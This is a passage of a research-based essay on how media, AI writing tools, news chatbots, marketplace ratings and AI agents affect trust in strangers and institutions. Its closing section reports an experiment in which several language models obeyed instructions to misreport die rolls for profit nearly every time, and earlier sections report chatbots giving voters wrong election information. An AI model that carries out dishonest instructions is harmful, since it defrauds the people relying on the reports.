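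Participants were much better at judging how much these users post. The 3% of accounts that had ever posted a severely toxic comment produced a third of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, and participants in the first survey guessed 38%. These accounts posted, on average, about sixteen times as much as an ordinary one. Someone who reads comments at random will see these accounts about a third of the time. If they assume that every comment comes from a different person, they will conclude that a third of users are like this.

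The size of the error depends on what counts as toxic. The 3% figure covers comments that software predicts nine in ten people would find severely toxic. Lee and colleagues recalculated the figure with looser definitions.

| Share of people who would find the comment severely toxic | Reddit accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 13.9% |
| 70% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 29.4% |
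| 50% | 33.1% |

Under the loosest definition, the average guess was only about eight points too high, but participants had read the strict definition before they guessed. In the second survey, they were also good at identifying which of 20 real comments the software had classed as severely toxic. They seem to have understood the definition and still overestimated how many people it covered.

In the third study, Lee and colleagues told some of the 611 participants the true figures, while the rest read about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt more positive and were less inclined to think that Americans were in moral decline, but the estimated effects on cynicism and generalized trust were close to zero. A correction about social media users may be too narrow to change someone's view of people in general, or too brief to undo an impression formed over years. In either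 case, a mistaken belief about social media users does not by itself show that social media has lowered generalized trust.

### AI that changes the tone

AI writing tools can change how people appear to others. The simplest of these tools suggest short replies that the user can send with one tap. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy question in a messaging app. The app randomly offered Google's suggested replies to both people, one of them or neither, and suggestions made up about 14% of the messages sent. The random assignment allowed the researchers to isolate the effect of using suggestions. People felt closer to partners who used more of them and rated those partners as more cooperative. However, they gave lower ratings to partners they suspected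 of using suggested replies.

A second experiment, with 291 pairs, tested whether the wording of the suggestions mattered. Conversations were more negative when the app offered negative replies than when it offered positive ones or Google's usual ones. The difference almost disappeared when Hohenstein and colleagues removed the suggested messages from the analysis, so the change in tone came mainly from those messages. In the first experiment, however, people whose partners used more suggestions wrote somewhat more positively themselves.

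Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a more ambitious tool in conversations about gun laws. In October 2022, they recruited 1,574 people and paired supporters of stricter laws with people who did not want them. In some pairs, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, suggested ways for one person to reword certain messages before sending them. One suggestion restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and a third made the message more polite. People accepted a rewording about two thirds of the time, and the topics they discussed did not change.

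When a person received at least one suggestion, their partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. The partner also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect political opponents and let them make their case. The gain in reciprocity was about 6 points in chats long enough for all four planned rounds of suggestions. The tool did not change participants' views on gun policy.

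The reciprocity questions were about everyone who disagrees with the respondent on guns, not only the partner. A conversation with one stranger therefore changed people's attitudes towards a large group of strangers. AI could affect generalized trust only through this kind of generalisation. But when Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect.

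AI suggestions may also affect whom people choose to talk to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) ran 80 online sessions with 711 US residents in total. Participants discussed a divisive subject in small chat groups for four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each round. In some sessions, an AI system suggested messages that firmly pressed the user's opinion. In others, the system also took the rest of the group's views into account and suggested messages that acknowledged their points and looked for common ground.

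The common-ground suggestions made participants less likely to end up in groups of like-minded people. The correlation between group members' opinions fell by 0.135, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suggestions that pressed the user's own opinion had no significant effect on this measure, but they widened the gap in average opinion between groups. Participants without AI help wrote less warmly the more they disagreed with their group, while those with common-ground suggestions wrote about as warmly however much they disagreed.

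Huq and colleagues also tried telling people to acknowledge others' points and be cooperative. This made their messages slightly more positive but did not reduce sorting by opinion. This comparison is weaker than the others because the team ran these sessions in May 2026, about ten months after the main experiment, and so could not randomly assign people between the two.

### Do kinder messages give a truer picture?

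Someone who stays in a mixed group hears from a wider range of people than someone who leaves, which should make their picture of others more accurate. But they learn less about what each person is like if an AI system has softened the messages. Whether their picture improves overall depends partly on how wrong it was to begin with.

Suppose that 70% of the people on a website are considerate and the rest are hostile. Considerate people write kindly 90% of the time, and hostile people 30% of the time. If everyone posts equally often, 72% of messages are kind, and a reader who knows these rates can work out that 70% of people are considerate. Now suppose an AI tool rewords half of the unkind messages to make them kind. The share of kind messages rises to 86%, and a reader who is unaware of the tool concludes that 93% of people are considerate.

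On a site where hostile people post more than others, the same tool could correct readers' underestimate of how many people are considerate. If hostile people write two thirds of the messages, only half of all messages are kind. A reader who assumes that everyone posts the same amount concludes that only a third of people are considerate. Rewording half of the unkind messages raises that estimate to 75%, which is close to the truth. Reddit, where a few accounts post a great deal, is more like this second site. But the errors from unequal posting and from rewording cancel out only by luck, and the reader still can't tell which kind messages came from hostile people.

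A softened message can also partly reflect its sender's views. Someone who accepts a polite rewording has at least chosen to be polite, and participants in the gun-policy chats turned down about a third of the opportunities to use one. Their attitudes seem to have changed too, because people who received the suggestions also scored higher on democratic reciprocity, by about as much as their partners did. In the group discussions, participants with common-ground suggestions were more positive even in the messages they wrote themselves. But they and the participants with one-sided suggestions sent 96% of the suggestions they used unchanged, so readers could learn little about them from the exact phrasing. If a tool softened every message automatically, readers couldn't even infer that the sender had chosen to be polite.

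A kind tone is also different from honesty. None of the three AI experiments reports a measure of generalized trust or puts money at stake between the partners. In the Bologna experiment, which did use money, polite threads raised the amount people sent but not the amount recipients gave back. The experimenters had written the polite comments themselves, which made strangers seem nicer without making them more trustworthy. The extra trust would lead to more exchanges that benefit both sides if senders had been too wary before, but it would expose them to more losses if they had judged strangers correctly.

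## What new media did to trust in governments and news

People can partly test their view of strangers by dealing with them. Few ever see a minister award a contract or an editor check a story, so most of what they know about such conduct comes through media. A reporter who uncovers a bribe gives readers a good reason to trust the government less, but an invented story would also lower their trust if they believed it. We therefore can't tell from a fall in institutional trust alone whether a medium informed people or misled them.

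Suppose a citizen thinks there is an even chance that the government is corrupt. In a given year, independent journalists would uncover a scandal in 90% of corrupt governments and 30% of clean ones, since even a clean government employs a few corrupt officials. News of a scandal raises the citizen's estimate from 50% to 75%, and a year without one lowers it to about 13%. If a censor blocks all such news, the citizen learns nothing from its absence, and the estimate stays at 50%. A new source of independent news should therefore lower trust in corrupt governments and raise it in clean ones.

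False stories make this reasoning unreliable. If people on social media invent so many scandals that readers see one for 80% of clean governments, a scandal is weak evidence and should raise the estimated chance of corruption only to 53%. Readers who don't know that so many scandals are invented will still raise their estimate to 75%.

### Videomalaise and the virtuous circle

In 1976, the American political scientist Michael Robinson argued that television news was making viewers cynical about politics, an effect that became known as videomalaise. After he showed people *The Selling of the Pentagon*, a CBS documentary about the US military's publicity campaigns, they had a lower opinion of the military and less confidence in their own ability to understand politics. In national surveys, people who relied on television for political news were also more cynical than those who used other sources.

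The documentary was about things the military had done, so some of the lost confidence may have been deserved. The survey result may reflect cynical people preferring television to newspapers, rather than television making people cynical.

Pippa Norris reached the opposite conclusion in *A Virtuous Circle* (2000), which drew on surveys from Europe and the United States. People who followed the news most closely, on television as well as in print, knew more about politics, trusted political institutions more and took part more in politics. Norris proposed that people interested in politics follow the news, which makes them more informed, trusting and interested. But trusting people may also follow the news more without being changed by it. The two sides were also partly measuring different things, because someone can watch a lot of television but very little news.

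In a 2005 study, Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves filmed actors playing politicians in two versions of a televised debate. Both versions used the same arguments, but in one the politicians were polite, and in the other they interrupted each other and rolled their eyes. Viewers who saw the rude version trusted politicians and Congress less afterwards. They had learned nothing extra about policy or corruption, so it is hard to see their loss of trust as warranted. But Mutz and Reeves measured trust soon after the viewing, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether people get used to rudeness.

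### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The spread of mobile broadband let researchers study these questions across most of the world. Third-generation (3G) networks were the first to let people browse freely and share video on their phones, and they brought social media to many more users. The world had 4 mobile broadband subscriptions per hundred people in 2007 and 70 by 2018. Some regions got coverage years before others.

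In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Interviewers asked whether people had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in government. Guriev and colleagues compared how the answers changed as coverage grew in each region. This removes lasting differences between regions, such as a capital that is always richer and more critical than the countryside. They also adjusted for changes that affected all regions in the same year, and for income, unemployment and democracy.

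Over the decade, mobile broadband coverage reached an additional 39% of the average region's population. This growth lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought corruption was widespread by 1.4 points, from 77%. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points. The decade's growth lowered government approval as much as a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment would, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet*. These figures include people who never went online, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

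Approval of the government did not start to fall before 3G coverage arrived, which suggests that phone companies were not simply expanding fastest where people were already turning against it. Lightning damages transmitters and so slows the building of networks, so Guriev and colleagues also compared regions with frequent and infrequent lightning. The comparison confirmed the main result. Stormy regions may differ in other ways, so this check is imperfect, but two others support the result. The older 2G networks, which carried texts and very little of the web, did not lower approval. And 3G did not make people less satisfied with their lives or more pessimistic about the future, so social media probably did not lower approval by spreading general gloom.

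The effect varied between countries in a way that suggests people were learning about their governments. Approval fell only where governments did not censor the internet, even though 3G also brought more people online in countries with censorship. Among countries without internet censorship, approval fell more where the government controlled newspapers and broadcasters, since people there had few other independent sources. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval rose. According to FREE Policy Briefs, these were about 10% of countries, and approval may have risen because people there learned how much worse other governments were.

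Guriev and colleagues also found that real corruption raised people's perception of corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. This held for both of their sources on corruption: an International Monetary Fund index of corruption incidents, based on analysts' country reports, and the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of records about offshore companies.

3G also strengthened this link more in countries with less corruption overall. The earlier example helps explain why. After a scandal, someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the government was corrupt raises that estimate to 25%, while someone who started at 90% goes up only to 96%.

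This is good evidence that part of the fall in confidence was warranted, but Guriev and colleagues had no data to measure how much false stories contributed. Their results for 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries suggest that accurate information does not fully explain the fall. The growth of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in the average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only learned that their government was corrupt, some of them should have switched to non-populist opposition parties. Populist messages may spread more easily on social media, or voters may have lost faith in all the established parties.

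### A newspaper quiz about AI images

Exposing corruption depends on readers believing the evidence. AI can now produce convincing photographs of events that never happened. These might lead people to doubt real photographs and the newspapers that print them, or help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake. But readers who doubt what they see elsewhere could also have more reason to use a newspaper that checks its pictures.

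Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested both possibilities with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short quiz. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The others saw real photographs and had to say which country each was taken in. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the other.

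Readers who took the AI quiz became 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also had less trust in every outlet they were asked about, including public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, social media platforms and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The fall was very small. On a scale from 0 to 3, average trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was 2.91 without the AI quiz and about 0.02 lower with it. An index of trust in all the outlets fell by about 0.1 standard deviations.

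Yet these readers used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 people whose visits Campante and colleagues could track, those who had taken the AI quiz visited 2.5% more often over the next three days, and read more political and economic news in particular. This effect faded within about two weeks, but the effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 4% of readers in the comparison group had cancelled, and the AI quiz reduced that rate by roughly a third.

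People can trust a news source less and still use it more, because they choose between sources. Suppose a newspaper gets 5% of its stories wrong and a social media feed gets 20% wrong. AI fakes then add 10 percentage points to the feed's error rate but only 2 to the newspaper's, because its staff catch most of them. The newspaper is now wrong 7% of the time, so readers should trust it a little less. But the feed is wrong 30% of the time, so the newspaper's advantage has grown from 15 points to 23. In the model that Campante and colleagues use, only outlets that are good enough at catching fakes gain readers, and worse ones lose them.

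Most participants already paid for the newspaper and trusted it almost completely. The quiz did not change how often the least frequent readers visited, so there is no sign that worry about fakes leads people with little interest in the news to read more of it. Someone who distrusts all newspapers might respond to such worry by avoiding the news altogether. The fall in trust may also have been brief. Campante and colleagues detected no effect on either concern or trust when they surveyed a different sample in February 2026. However, average trust in the newspaper in that survey was 2.997 out of 3, so there was almost no variation to explain.

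### Chatbots as a source of news and voting information

AI systems are increasingly used to deliver news as well as to fake it. For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September 2026. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of people used a tool such as ChatGPT every week, up from 34% a year before. Only 9% used one to get news, but that was up from 3% in 2024. People also come across AI-written answers without seeking them out, and 57% had seen one in search results in the past week.

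Trust in chatbot answers varies greatly depending on who is asked. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, put trust in news at 37%, the lowest since 2015, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette reports that only a fifth of people in that survey trusted chatbot answers, and only 6% in Britain. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* and Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) both report much higher trust among people who use chatbots.

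| Who answered | What they were asked about | Share trusting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public in 48 markets | News in general | 37% | University of Oxford |
| The public in 48 markets | Answers from AI chatbots | About 20% | Press Gazette |
| Chatbot users in the same survey | AI-generated news | 44% | The Decoder |
| People in nine countries who used AI for news | The answers they got | 72% | Simon |

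People who distrust chatbots mostly don't use them, which probably explains much of the gap in trust between users and everyone else. The two figures for users also come from different countries and are based on different questions, so the higher one is not evidence that trust is rising.

Use can rise without trust, as with the German newspaper. In the nine-country survey, 64% said a main reason for using AI was getting answers faster and more easily, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Simon and colleagues found that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with AI-made news under human oversight, and 67% with news made by people. A news organisation that hands its reporting to AI could therefore lose trust even if its stories are accurate.

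Relying on chatbots for convenience is risky when a wrong answer can do harm, as it can for a voter. Shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) described a test of seven AI services. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test and had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

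*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises October data in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors were serious enough to mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. If errors were independent, a voter who asked four questions would have about a one in five chance of getting at least one of these misleading answers.

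The risk depended heavily on which chatbot the voter used. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website.

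Other tests gave quite different error rates. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, judged 12% of English answers inaccurate or outdated and another 16% incomplete or unclear. For *AI and Elections*, the nonprofit States United collected 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in three states in early 2026. Outright errors had fallen to zero since its tests the year before, CyberScoop reports, but 89% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete.

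Chatbots gave worse answers to more demanding requests. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. The chatbots often got candidates and races wrong, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-made.

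Mistakes like these could lower trust in elections even when officials have done nothing wrong. A voter who turns up after the deadline may blame the chatbot or conclude that the election office changed the date without telling anyone. The testers checked the answers but did not follow voters, so it is unclear how many people acted on the errors or whom they blamed. If chatbots affect trust as 3G did, accurate answers about governments will lower confidence in corrupt ones and may raise it in clean ones.

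### Does distrust of institutions spread to strangers?

There are good reasons to think that people who lose confidence in institutions will also become warier of one another. Police and courts make cheating risky, so someone who thinks they work well can expect better behaviour from strangers, although strictly speaking this is assurance rather than trust. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle add that people judge everyone else by how officials behave. If police officers take bribes, people can infer that others are paying them and that anyone who refuses will lose out.

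Rothstein and Daniel Eek tested this idea in 2009 with students in Sweden and Romania. The students imagined needing help from an official in an unfamiliar foreign city, and the researchers varied whether bribery was involved. Bribery lowered the students' trust in both the authorities and the people who lived there. But the students knew nothing else about the place, so one incident made up most of their evidence. A single incident would probably affect their view of people at home much less.

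Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen used Danish surveys that questioned the same people several years apart. They reported in 2016 that people who lost confidence in institutions tended to become less trusting of others, but they found little sign that trust in others affected confidence in institutions. Following the same people rules out fixed differences such as upbringing, but losing a job or being a crime victim could still lower both kinds of trust at once.

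Eric Uslaner, who disputed Gerbner's claims about television, thinks trust in government and trust in strangers have different causes. In his view, confidence in a government depends on who is in office and how well they perform, while people learn to trust strangers early in life and rarely change their minds. The two can differ widely, as they do in the Marquette polls. In Java, an additional television channel lowered trust in the president and in people in general by similar amounts, but the broadcasts may have affected each separately.

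Even if distrust of government spreads to other people, the effect of a new medium on generalized trust could be too small to notice. If losing confidence in the government made a person 20 percentage points less likely to say that most people can be trusted, the 2.5-point fall in confidence caused by 3G would lower generalized trust by half a point. That is too small to detect in an ordinary survey of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three points.

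The effect on trust in strangers may also depend on which institutions lose support. Rothstein and Stolle expect the police and courts, whose job is to treat everyone alike and catch people who cheat, to matter more than parliaments or parties. 3G lowered confidence in the courts but not in the local police, whose work people can see. Guriev and colleagues did not examine answers to the trust question, so they could not tell whether people in the same regions also lost trust in strangers.

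## Ratings, guarantees and AI agents that stand between strangers

Online marketplaces are among the most successful institutions for making it safe to deal with strangers. In eBay's early years, buyers posted cheques to strangers for goods they had never seen, and sellers received negative feedback in only about 1% of sales.

Marketplaces do this in several ways. Ratings show buyers how a seller treated earlier customers. With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. Refund guarantees cover the buyer's loss. Airbnb checks the identities of hosts and guests, which makes it harder for a cheat to return under another name. Proof of personhood, a credential tying an account to one real human, might do the same without revealing who that human is.

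Ratings keep sellers honest by putting their future sales at risk, though a bad rating doesn't help the customer who left it. Suppose an item sells for $15 and costs the seller $5 to ship. The seller earns $10 by shipping it and $15 by keeping the money and sending nothing, so a seller who cares only about money will cheat on a one-off sale. But if a second buyer will see the rating, the seller can earn $10 by shipping the first item and then $15 by cheating the second buyer. Even if the later money is worth only half as much to the seller, the total is worth $17.50, which is more than the $15 from cheating the first buyer and losing the second sale. A long record of honest sales is therefore weak evidence of how a seller would behave without ratings.

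### What a good rating is worth

Ratings can keep sellers honest only if buyers reward good ratings. Many studies have compared eBay sellers with high and low scores, but a seller with a high score may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by working with John Swanson, an experienced postcard dealer. Swanson prepared matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established eBay name and the other under a new name. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots sold under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

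The size of this premium suggests that eBay's buyers already thought fairly well of strangers. Buyers would bid roughly this way if they were certain the established seller would deliver and expected newcomers to fail about 8% of the time. In a smaller experiment, one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay a new seller.

Ratings can also help people trade outside their existing relationships. Eachnet, a Chinese auction site, introduced them in 2001, and Hongbin Cai and colleagues studied almost two million listings from before and after. With ratings, sellers with a good record sold more goods in more regions, and a seller's success was less closely linked to repeat customers.

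### Where ratings fail

Most scores are too high to be informative, as Nosko and Tadelis show with eBay's own data in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*. The average seller had 99.3% positive feedback, and at least half had a perfect score. A score of 98% put a seller in the bottom tenth. Buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left negative feedback.

Until 2008, eBay sellers could leave negative ratings for buyers, and fear of retaliation kept some buyers from reporting bad experiences. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found that when both sides left negative ratings, the seller's usually came within a day of the buyer's. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl followed about 15,000 users through the change and found that buyers became more satisfied, while sellers left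 the site no faster than before. Existing sellers had probably started to treat buyers better, so the new rule seems to have made them more trustworthy in practice.

An experiment supports the idea that missing criticism does harm. In a laboratory trust game described in *The Value of Bad Ratings* (Keser and Späth, 2020), players trusted one another less when they could leave only a positive rating or none than when they could also leave negative ratings.

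Businesses can also fake their reviews. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared travel sites where anyone could review a hotel with sites that accepted reviews only from people who had booked. The open sites had more extreme ratings, especially for hotels with competitors nearby, as we would expect if hotels were praising themselves and criticizing their rivals. In China, sellers on Alibaba's marketplace could buy a fake reputation on a separate market set up for that purpose.

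A bad seller can also put buyers off other sellers. Nosko and Tadelis built a measure of seller quality that buyers couldn't see and that counted missing feedback against the seller. Buyers who dealt with low-scoring sellers were less likely to use eBay again. When eBay ranked better sellers higher in search results for a random group of buyers, that group came back more often. People seem to judge a whole marketplace by a single deal. But a buyer who gives up on eBay may have lost faith in how the company polices its sellers rather than in people generally.

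### Trust and assurance

The distinction between trust and assurance comes from the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi. To illustrate assurance, he imagined someone with a device in their throat that releases a thousand needles whenever they break a promise. Anyone who knows about the device can rely on that person's promises without believing the person is honest.

Yamagishi used the distinction to explain why Americans expressed more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did, even though Japan seemed the more cooperative society. He argued that Japanese people spent more of their lives in stable groups, where cheaters were easily caught and had a lot to lose. They could count on good behaviour without judging anyone's character, so they got less practice at dealing with outsiders. Americans moved between groups more often and had more to gain from trusting strangers. By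 the same reasoning, a marketplace that guarantees every deal could keep people from developing generalized trust.

A comparison of two countries cannot establish this, and researchers disagree about whether constraints on behaviour help to build trust. Robbins (2016) describes an influential view, common in economics and political science, that they do, and an opposing view in sociology and social psychology that they raise trust at first but undermine it in the long run.

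### Experiments with a simulated market

In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust*, Kuwabara (2015) tested whether ratings do the same damage as stricter controls. In the first experiment, 101 students acted as clients in an online market for services. In each round they had ten points and could hire an agent for up to ten hours at one point an hour. Good work earned the client three points an hour, and poor work earned half a point. Software played all the agents and always delivered good work, but the students thought the agents were other people.

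Kuwabara randomly placed each student in one of four markets. The first had no safeguards. In the second, agents who did poor work had a 90% chance of being fined under a contract. The third paired the client with the same agent every time, and the fourth displayed ratings. After eight rounds, all the students moved to a market without safeguards and dealt with new agents for three more rounds. A companion experiment put 83 students in the agent's position and measured how much good work they delivered.

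| Safeguard in the first stage | Clients' trust while it lasted | Clients' trust afterwards, compared with having had no safeguard | Agents' honesty afterwards, on the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with fines | Almost complete | Lower | Slightly lower (not statistically significant) |
| Same partner every time | Higher than with no safeguard | No different | No different |
| Ratings | Higher than with no safeguard | Higher, by about 1.6 hours out of ten | Higher, or no different if compared with the other group's first rounds |

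The results for contracts fit Yamagishi's argument, but those for ratings do not. Kuwabara's explanation is that ratings reduce the risk without removing it, so clients who hire a well-rated agent still take a chance and come to see themselves as trusting. With a contract, clients can attribute their decision entirely to the fine. Dealing repeatedly with one partner did not make people more trusting of others, which also casts doubt on the hope that trust learned in a club will spread to strangers.

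Kuwabara ran the experiments again at another university to check whether the students with contracts had trusted less afterwards only because the new market felt so risky by comparison. This time the contract was weaker and imposed the fine only half the time. Clients now trusted agents about equally under contracts and ratings, but those who had used ratings still trusted more once the safeguards were gone. In a survey a day or two later about whether most people are honest and kind, the ratings group averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale and the contracts group 4.1. These experiments compared only contracts and ratings, so we can't tell from the survey whether ratings had raised generalized trust or contracts had lowered it.

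### Do guarantees crowd out trust?

The crowding-out argument begins with the claim that people credit good behaviour to the guarantee instead of the person. Kuwabara's results are consistent with this, but none of the experiments measured how participants explained their own or their partners' behaviour. Robbins argues that constraints raise trust only to the extent that people attribute another person's trustworthiness to the situation. If so, the extra trust should disappear when the situation changes.

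The argument also assumes that people would learn more about strangers without the guarantee. Kuwabara's unprotected clients learned surprisingly little. They gained two points for each hour of good work and lost half a point for each hour of poor work, so by the simple rule for when to trust, hiring made sense if more than one agent in five was honest. Yet they bought only three to four hours out of ten on average, even as one agent after another did good work. People this cautious may avoid unprotected deals with strangers. If so, they would buy nothing without a refund guarantee, and the guarantee is unlikely to deprive them of experience.

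It is unclear whether the loss carries over to other settings. In the laboratory, students who had used contracts became less trusting when they moved to a similar market without them. Going from eBay to a local classifieds site is much the same, but lending a neighbour a ladder is less similar. Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck ran a related experiment in which real people played the partners. After they removed the ratings, trust and trustworthiness fell back to the level of the group that had never had them. Cooperation had rarely been above 50% while the ratings were in place, so ratings may raise trust only when most people behave well.

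For the argument to matter to society, the effect would also have to last. Kuwabara recruited 475 people with eBay accounts to play a trust game and asked about their feedback scores either before or after the game. Those with more positive feedback sent more money, but only if they had just reported their scores. Without this reminder, neither a person's eBay history nor being an active user made a difference.

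Ratings are also a reason to doubt that the platforms using them have raised generalized trust. *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange* notes that some platforms claim to create personal relationships between their users, but it points out that uncertainty lets people show trust by taking a risk, and ratings reduce uncertainty.

The experiments suggest that ratings are unlikely to do much harm and that strict guarantees might do some. Real marketplaces increasingly combine the two. Kuwabara notes that eBay users have gained access to escrow and credit card fraud protection, which work more like contracts than ratings.

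### AI agents as go-betweens

On a marketplace, the user chooses a seller and decides whether to take the risk. An AI agent can do both, and can also handle the messages and haggling. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are current examples of personal agents.

An agent could screen strangers better than a person. It can read hundreds of reviews where a buyer would glance at the score, and Nosko and Tadelis's hidden measure shows that the score leaves out useful information. However, Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) reports that AI models favour competence and integrity much as people do, but apply these standards more rigidly. Their judgements can also be more consistently biased across demographic traits, and differ considerably between models.

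Consistent errors are especially harmful to the people they affect. If ten buyers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest seller, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the seller is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same result each time, the chance is 20%. An honest person could then find that nobody will deal with them, and would have good reason to trust strangers less.

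Screening also affects what users see. If 90 of 100 sellers are honest, and an agent blocks eight of the ten dishonest ones and 18 of the honest ones, the user deals with the other 74 and finds that 97% of them are honest. But if the agent reports that it blocked 26 suspicious sellers, the user may conclude that a quarter of all sellers are dishonest, when only a tenth are and most of the blocked sellers were honest.

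### Fewer chances to learn about strangers

Even when every deal goes well, the user may learn little about whether strangers can be trusted. Someone who buys a second-hand bicycle through an agent might never read the seller's messages or judge whether the seller seems honest. They may credit the good result to the agent, as buyers can credit it to a refund guarantee. If Kuwabara is right that people become more trusting by watching themselves take risks, leaving the decision to an agent removes that opportunity too. Little is lost when an agent reorders printer ink from a large shop, but more would be lost in second-hand sales, room rentals and odd jobs, where the user would otherwise deal with another person.

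People may be willing to put an AI system between themselves and strangers. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why*, asked 289 adults in China and 288 in the United States to rate their trust in various people and kinds of AI from 1 to 5. In both countries, people trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. The gap between AI and strangers was 1.4 to 1.7 standard deviations in China, depending on the kind of AI, and 0.7 to 0.9 in the United States. Americans trusted software such as chatbots about as much as they trusted relatives they did not know well and ordinary friends.

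The comparison is somewhat inexact. The examples of AI included smart speakers and robot vacuum cleaners as well as chatbots and military robots. Trusting a vacuum cleaner mostly means expecting it to work, while trusting a stranger means expecting them not to take advantage of you. The survey also asked about strangers in only one question, which didn't describe a situation. Its results don't show whether people would rather have an agent negotiate with a seller than do it themselves.

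Wary people have the most to learn from dealing with strangers, so it matters whether they are the quickest to delegate those dealings to AI agents. The survey evidence is mixed. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* compared 38 countries and found that people trusted AI more where they trusted one another less, with a correlation of −0.35. But within both countries that Zhang and colleagues studied, individuals who trusted strangers more also trusted AI more. These findings are compatible, because countries with low trust may differ in other ways that make AI popular, such as having more corrupt officials.

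*The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* found that people who believed in the general goodwill of others scored slightly lower on trust in AI but also lower on distrust of it. The correlation between countries accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust in AI, which is too weak to settle the question.

### Cheating through a machine

Agents could also change how honestly people behave. People who would be ashamed to lie may be more comfortable setting a goal and letting software do the lying. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report of all ten rolls earned 35 cents, and reporting a 6 every time earned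 60.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways, which differed in how explicit they had to be about cheating.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the results themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
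| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results for them were much the same.

The 15% figure is hard to interpret because the dial had seven settings and Köbis and colleagues counted only the most accurate one as honest. Someone who set it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. People who chose a middle setting may have been undecided or looking for a compromise, rather than deciding to report a false number. The fall to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules is easier to interpret, because they had to specify each false report.

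Most people instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask the AI model to cheat more than the human. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused, although they earned more for following instructions.

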